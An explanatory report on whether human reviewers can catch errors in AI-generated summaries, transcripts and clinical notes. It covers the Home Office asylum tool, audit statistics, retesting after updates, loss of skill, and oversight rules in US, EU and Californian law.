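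Norris also stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth thinks this conflicts with the time saving, because the pilot measured the 23 minutes as time saved on reviewing transcripts. In his view, the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That may be too strong, since a caseworker who already knows the outline of a case may read the transcript faster, and users in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. A record of which pages caseworkers opened would help settle the question.

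Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. In the first review, 45 (22%) failed and Illingworth reports that 139 passed, which leaves 19 without a clear result. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of those failed, or 15% of the original 203.

The first figure is well above the pilot's 9%, but the two may not measure the same thing. Since the rollout, a summary has failed if specialists judge it useless for getting to know the case or score it 2 or lower for factual consistency. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score there doesn't make it fail. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that lacked information, so the later figures may undercount omissions.

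The number of summaries the department checked matters more than the percentage, which Open Rights Group criticises as too low at 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate at the second review is probably between 10% and 20% for the whole caseload, whether that is 7,000 summaries or 70,000.

The sample is too small to compare groups, though. If it included 20 interviews in Tigrinya and three of their summaries failed, the true failure rate for that language could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) pointed out that the pilot's errors might not have been spread evenly across nationalities and languages.

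In October 2026, the Home Office said it regularly monitored the tools and had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. The borders inspectorate was considering whether to inspect the tools.

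### How many outputs to audit

In an audit, someone compares a random sample of outputs with their sources after operators have acted on the outputs. The formula used earlier for the sentences in a note also gives the chance that the sample contains at least one error.

| Outputs audited | Chance of finding an error if 1% have one | Chance if 0.1% have one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% |
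| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 2,995 | Almost 100% | 95% |

If one output in 100 has a serious error, an organisation that audits 100 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no serious errors. It would need to audit 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, close to the 300 that the rule of three gives. These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they miss one in five, the number needed rises to 373.

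Noticing that a tool has got worse is harder than finding an error. Suppose a tool's normal error rate is 1% and an update raises it to 3%. A centre that audits 100 outputs a month would expect one error before the update and three afterwards, but either number could easily occur by chance in any month. With 300 audits a month, it would expect three errors before and nine afterwards. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal months and notice the change in the first month about 79% of the time.

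At ten minutes each, 300 audits take 50 hours. Auditing only the critical items in most of the sample would reduce the time. The sample must come from all outputs, including those nobody complained about, or it won't give the true error rate. If the centre samples extra translated or noisy calls, it should weight the results as in the transcript tests.

The audits also give a rough estimate of the detection rate in real work, but this takes a long time. At an error rate of 1%, 300 audits a month will find only about 36 errors in a year.

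### Corrections and incident reports

Logging operators' corrections takes almost no effort if the software does it automatically, but a fall in corrections can mean either that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking. The expected number of valid corrections is the number of outputs × the error rate (p) × the detection rate (d), so the log alone isn't enough to separate the two rates. An audit makes it possible to separate them, as in these invented results for a centre that produces 10,000 outputs a month.

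| Month | Corrections | Error rate found by audit | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 120 | 2% | 60% |
| June, if the tool has improved | 40 | 0.67% | 60% |
| June, if people are checking less | 40 | 2% | 20% |

A manager who sees only the number of corrections may take a fall as good news, whether the tool has improved or operators are checking less. The log is more useful if it also records how often operators open the source. If corrections and source views fall together, operators are probably checking less, though they may have good reason to if the tool has improved.

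Voluntary reports are even harder to interpret. Home Office caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the department produced about 70,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, there were about 10,000 faulty summaries and one report for every 1,500 of them. The number of summaries is only an estimate, but even if it were ten times too high, caseworkers would have reported fewer than 1% of the faulty ones. Illingworth notes that the number of reports is better evidence about the inbox than about the summaries. A caseworker who notices a mistake and turns to the transcript gains nothing by reporting it.

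Incident reports are still worth collecting because a single report can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to test for. For each incident, the organisation should save the source, the output, the software version and a record of what the operator did. It can then search other outputs for the same mistake and add the case to its tests. It should also collect reports of near misses, such as a wrong address that the crew corrected by ringing back.

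The people who are described in the outputs, or who act on them, are often best placed to notice an error. A patient may know that the allergy in a note is wrong, and a paramedic will discover that the house number doesn't exist. But asylum claimants can't report a bad summary, because the Home Office doesn't give them details of its tools, as Norris confirmed. The department therefore has to use audits to find the errors that claimants might have reported.

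### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the version the organisation tested. Open Rights Group warns that Microsoft, which hosts the model behind the asylum summaries, regularly updates and replaces versions, so the tool's behaviour might change without the department knowing. A contract can require notice of changes, and a customer can sometimes stay on one version until the supplier withdraws it. The organisation's own changes can also affect the tool's behaviour, including new instructions to the model, a different summary template or a new telephone system.

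Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pilot's results still apply to the asylum tool. Open Rights Group described the model as GPT-4 in January 2026 and GPT-4o in October, and Illingworth found no published government document that named it. The 2026 errors may therefore come from different software than the version specialists checked in 2024.

An organisation can test every new version on a fixed set of checked cases and on some cases that no earlier version has processed. Someone should look at each case where the old and new versions differ, because a version that makes fewer errors overall can still introduce new ones. For example, if the old version gets 10 of 500 addresses wrong and the new one gets eight wrong, six of those eight may be new errors, all on calls in Spanish. If the new version passes, the organisation can run it silently alongside the old one for a few days before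 switching.

Monitoring can also lapse once a tool is in routine use. The Home Office has a second AI tool, which searches information about asylum seekers' countries of origin. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing it after its launch. By August, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a new minister had confirmed that this testing had ended. A fixed timetable, with a named person who must explain any missed test, would make such lapses less likely.

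### When the tool fails

Operators need to know what to do when the tool stops working, because an outage adds work. If a summary cuts the time to review a transcript from 72 to 49 minutes, losing the summary increases it by 47%. An organisation that has reduced its staff in line with the saving will fall behind as soon as the tool fails. Caseworkers can usually postpone a decision, but dispatchers can't keep callers waiting, so a dispatch centre needs extra people on call or another centre that can take some of its calls.

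Gan and Gan suggest that reviewers can also be more suspicious during an outage. In their model, when reviewers accepted false alarms on 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%, the least practised organisation's detection rate at the start of an outage rose from 21.5% to 50.6%. This makes sense if someone can review the flagged outputs or ask the caller again, but not if each flag sends out another ambulance.

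A centre can test its fallback plan before relying on it by switching off the tool during a quiet shift with extra staff present. The test will show whether staff can find the recording, take down an address unaided and reach an interpreter. It may also show that some have never done these things without the tool.

### Keeping people able to check

People who rarely work without a tool may gradually lose the ability to do so. Gan and Gan's model gives an economic reason why an organisation might let this happen. While an automated checker works well, a more skilled human reviewer catches few additional errors, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice.

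All the model's detection rates come from a simulation. After ten periods of retraining, the gap between the best-prepared and worst-prepared organisations shrank from about 53 percentage points to 6. But a period has no fixed length, so a hospital can't use this result to work out how many weeks its staff would need. The model also assumes that skill fades at a steady rate without practice, and an organisation would have to measure that rate for its own work.

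There is some evidence of lost skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures done without the AI. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the fall. In a simulator study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no study has yet isolated how a change in practice affects people's later ability to find errors unaided.

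Their calculation of how much skill to hold in reserve is useful even without the simulation. Suppose a centre needs 10 people who can work without the tool, loses 10% of them each month and can't have replacements ready until the fourth month of an outage. If it starts with 10, it will have only about seven by then. It needs to start with 14 (10 ÷ 0.9³, rounded up) to still have 10 when the replacements arrive.

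Staff turnover can cause the same loss even if nobody forgets anything. Tuckett found that 42.2% of asylum caseworkers left in a year. At that rate, about a third of the caseworkers employed before the tool arrived would remain after two years, although experienced people may leave more slowly than new recruits. The replacements for those who leave may never have assessed a long transcript without first reading a summary.

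Some industries require regular practice. US rules require reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. A dispatch centre could have everyone work a few hours a month with the transcript hidden. Hours of practice don't guarantee skill, so the centre should also test people using seeded errors and no automated checker. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 faulty and 100 correct cases can reveal only a large loss of skill, so a centre should combine results across people and repeat the test.

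Practice without the tool reduces the time it saves, but the reduction can be small. If caseworkers handled one case in ten without a summary, the average saving would fall from 23 minutes per case to just under 21. If software chose those cases at random, they would also provide a permanent comparison group, so the department could keep measuring whether decisions were better or worse with the tool.

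## What laws and regulators require of the person who checks

A legal duty to review an output applies even if an organisation's own tests show that the review catches few errors. Some rules make the reviewer sign for the result, while others require developers to build tools that someone can review. None of the rules below sets a minimum detection rate, so an organisation can comply with all of them and still have a check that doesn't work.

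### Clinical decisions in the United States

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and support the clinician's judgement without directing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them.

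*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration applies these criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding. In the agency's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the last criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

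Software that fails the criterion is legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require the developer to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. This is sensible because the tool gets more outside scrutiny when its user has less time to check it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March industry briefing, lists stroke and sepsis alarms as devices. By the same reasoning, an alert for cardiac arrest during an emergency call would probably be one too.

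But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. In one of its examples, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but would enforce them if the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours. However, an FDA official, Aneesh Deoras, said at the briefing that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours would necessarily fail the criterion.

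The evidence only partly supports the FDA's reasoning. A clinician with ten seconds can't review much, but the experiment with company emissions tables showed that more time doesn't guarantee a good review.

Reviewing the basis for a recommendation is also different from comparing an output with its source. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's method, data and test results in plain language, and show which of a patient's data are missing or corrupted. A nurse could learn from a notice about missing data that a summary covers only some of the patient's notes. But however well the nurse understands the method, that knowledge isn't enough to tell that a transcript contains the wrong dose.

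Some developers may need to test whether clinicians can review the basis, but Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations on what such tests should show. A seeded-error test would be a good choice. The rules may change, since the FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them after release.

### Human oversight in the European Union

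The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The amended rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

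The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether people who are aware of the bias resist it. There is little evidence that awareness is enough, and even physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were still susceptible to faulty suggestions.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, national or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

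The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch crews, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients, as quoted in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, classifies a tool that listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency as high-risk, even though it only assists the call-taker. But a tool that transcribes calls and picks out keywords is outside this category because it does not evaluate or classify the calls. In the Elm Street case, the cardiac arrest alert would therefore be high-risk, but the transcription program that got the house number wrong would not.

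Many tools for case handlers would also be exempt from the high-risk rules. According to the Commission, a program that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits is exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. A program that transcribes and summarises an interview is exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary.

This reasoning is circular unless someone tests the check. The tool is exempt from the rules on human oversight because a person will check it, but nobody has to show that the person can find its errors. A case handler who took part in a ten-minute interview may well notice a wrong statement in the summary, but one reviewing a long medical file may read only the summary, as critics of the Home Office's asylum tool fear. The exemption for translating benefit applications is harder to defend. The Commission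 considers the translation a necessary step that does not decide eligibility, but a case handler who can't read the original can't tell if the translation has changed a date or an income.

These examples may change because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) invited comments on the classification.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to any of these systems. The EU postponed it in 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

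The delay gives organisations time to decide how they will demonstrate oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a dispatcher's screen has an override button and a warning about automation bias, but only an experiment could show whether dispatchers press the button when the alert is wrong.

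### A translator's review and an officer's signature

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care. The requirement also applies if accuracy is essential or the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions with doses would normally meet at least one of these conditions.

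This rule requires the reviewer to have the skills to find the errors. A physician who reads a back-translation would not satisfy it unless they were also a qualified translator. Getting a translator in time is difficult, although reviewing a draft may be quicker than translating from scratch. Translators can approve a hospital's most common instructions in advance, as with standard weather warnings.

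In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity but left the translation requirement in place. Hospitals should still confirm the current wording, because the government can amend the regulation.

California's SB 524, in effect since January 2026, requires each police force to have a policy that makes officers' reports written with AI disclose its use and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which audio or video it worked from.

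An officer who was at the scene can compare the draft with their memory and the footage, which is an advantage over a dispatcher who has only a summary. But the officer's signature doesn't prove that they watched the footage, and their memory of exactly who said what may be unreliable. In the Australian test of Draft One, the video revealed the reversed statement.

The requirement to keep the first draft may prove more useful than the requirement to sign the report. An auditor who has the draft, the final report and the footage can measure what share of errors officers catch in real work. Suppose an auditor compares 400 drafts with the footage and finds serious errors in 40. If officers corrected 26 of these before signing, they caught 65%. Without the drafts, the auditor would find only the 14 reports that still had errors and couldn't tell whether officers had caught most of the errors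 or hardly any.

### What guidance on AI scribes means by verification

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents that affect how health services use these tools. The 13 that deal with the tools directly treat the clinician's check as the central safeguard, but describe it differently. The table gives examples from these 13 documents and from one medical regulator's broader advice on AI.

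| Body | What it requires or warns about |
|---|---|
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | The clinician must confirm that the note is true, accurate and complete |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Someone must review the text before it enters the record, and the software must flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | The clinician remains responsible for a tool that may invent a diagnosis or leave out a treatment step |
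| Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board | The tool may confuse "does" with "does not" |
| NHS England | Clinicians may rely on the tool too much |
| Manitoba's medical regulator | Doctors must "verify and validate" AI text before it enters the record |

These requirements call for different checks. A clinician can look for a reversed "not" by reading each statement in the note, but has to go back to the consultation to confirm that the note is complete. Atiku found that the guidance mostly doesn't specify whether to compare the note with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's account. Few of the 13 documents state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should make time for it.

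A clinician who follows the guidance may also face different errors from month to month. Atiku cites a test by an NHS centre in south-west England that found errors in summaries from every product it tried. The centre also noted that the products' accuracy changed as suppliers updated them. None of the fairness documents Atiku discusses sets a level of unequal performance at which a clinic should stop using a tool, although some warn about accents and limited English.

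Atiku calls the common approach a "drafting fiction", meaning a convention, not a deception. AI text counts as a draft until a clinician approves it. It then becomes a professional record for which the clinician is responsible. The convention is reasonable if the clinician can carry out the review. Otherwise, approval makes the clinician responsible for errors that are still in the record.

The analysis covers only documents in English, and Atiku did all the coding. He first recorded 714 instances of documents addressing his topics, then removed 344 after rereading the sources. This was careful, but removing almost half of them shows how much depended on one person's judgement. The study also can't show what clinicians do in practice. Its main finding is still convincing because the documents' wording supports it. A clinic can easily check whether its local guidance specifies a method and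 a time.

### Who should answer for a missed error

Making operators responsible for what they sign has advantages. Someone who expects to answer for an error has a reason to look for it, and earlier research suggests that personal accountability can reduce automation bias. The operator may also know things that the developer can't, such as what the patient said ten minutes ago. And a patient or defendant harmed by a false record needs an identifiable person to question about it.

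One objection to requiring a signature is that it can move the blame to someone who had no time or means to find the error. Toro-Tobon criticises mandatory clinician review partly for this reason. Atiku warns that a rushed or unsupported review leaves the clinician responsible for errors the system helped to create.

Both arguments can be right, depending on the detection rate. Suppose that 1% of outputs contain a serious error and each check takes three minutes. An operator who can replay the recording and catches 80% of the errors finds one for about every six hours of checking. An operator who has only the summary and catches 5% finds one for every 100 hours. The threat of blame might persuade both operators to check, but the second would still have no recording to check against.

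Blaming whoever signed a faulty note is also a poor way to identify careless people. Suppose each clinician checks 4,000 notes a year, 40 of which have serious errors. A careful clinician who catches 80% of the errors will sign eight faulty notes, while a careless one who catches 40% will sign 24. If a hospital has three careful clinicians for every careless one, half of its missed errors will come from the careful ones. A single missed error is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. It is much stronger evidence if the clinician signed without opening the source when the rules required it, the source was easy to reach, and there was time.

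Shifting responsibility to operators can also give the organisation less reason to buy a better tool or allow more time for checking, if a signature protects it from the consequences of errors. Yet the organisation chooses the tool, the screen and the workload, so it has more control than the operator over both the error rate and the detection rate. Atiku's documents don't remove the organisation's responsibility entirely, since NHS England requires organisations that adopt scribes to carry out a safety assessment and monitor the tools. A fair rule would hold operators responsible for not doing checks they could have done, and the organisation responsible for making those checks possible.

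### Records that show a check was possible

An organisation that expects operators to answer for errors should be able to show that the operators had a realistic chance of finding them. A policy that tells staff to "review all AI output" doesn't show this. The records proposed below would be better evidence.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What did the operator have to check? | The items on the list and the source to compare them with |
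| Could they reach the source? | Whether the recording or record was available, and how long it took to open |
| Did they have time? | The measured time for a check, the number of outputs per shift and the time set aside |
| Could they recognise an error? | Their language skills and training, and the results of seeded-error tests for each type of error |
| Could they reject the output? | The procedure for working without the tool, and how often staff used it |
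| What did they change? | The AI draft, the final version, the software version and the time of each edit |

The entry on time is often the most informative. If a full check takes four minutes and a doctor signs 25 notes a day, checking them all takes 100 minutes. If the clinic sets aside 40 minutes, the doctor can fully check only ten. The clinic can add time, limit the check to critical items or use the tool for fewer consultations, but it shouldn't ask the doctor to certify that all 25 notes are complete.

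The wording of the signature should match what the person checked. A dispatcher who has confirmed only the address can record "address confirmed with caller", so the crew knows that the rest is unchecked. "Summary reviewed" would be misleading, particularly if the centre's own tests show that dispatchers catch only a quarter of the hazards missing from summaries.
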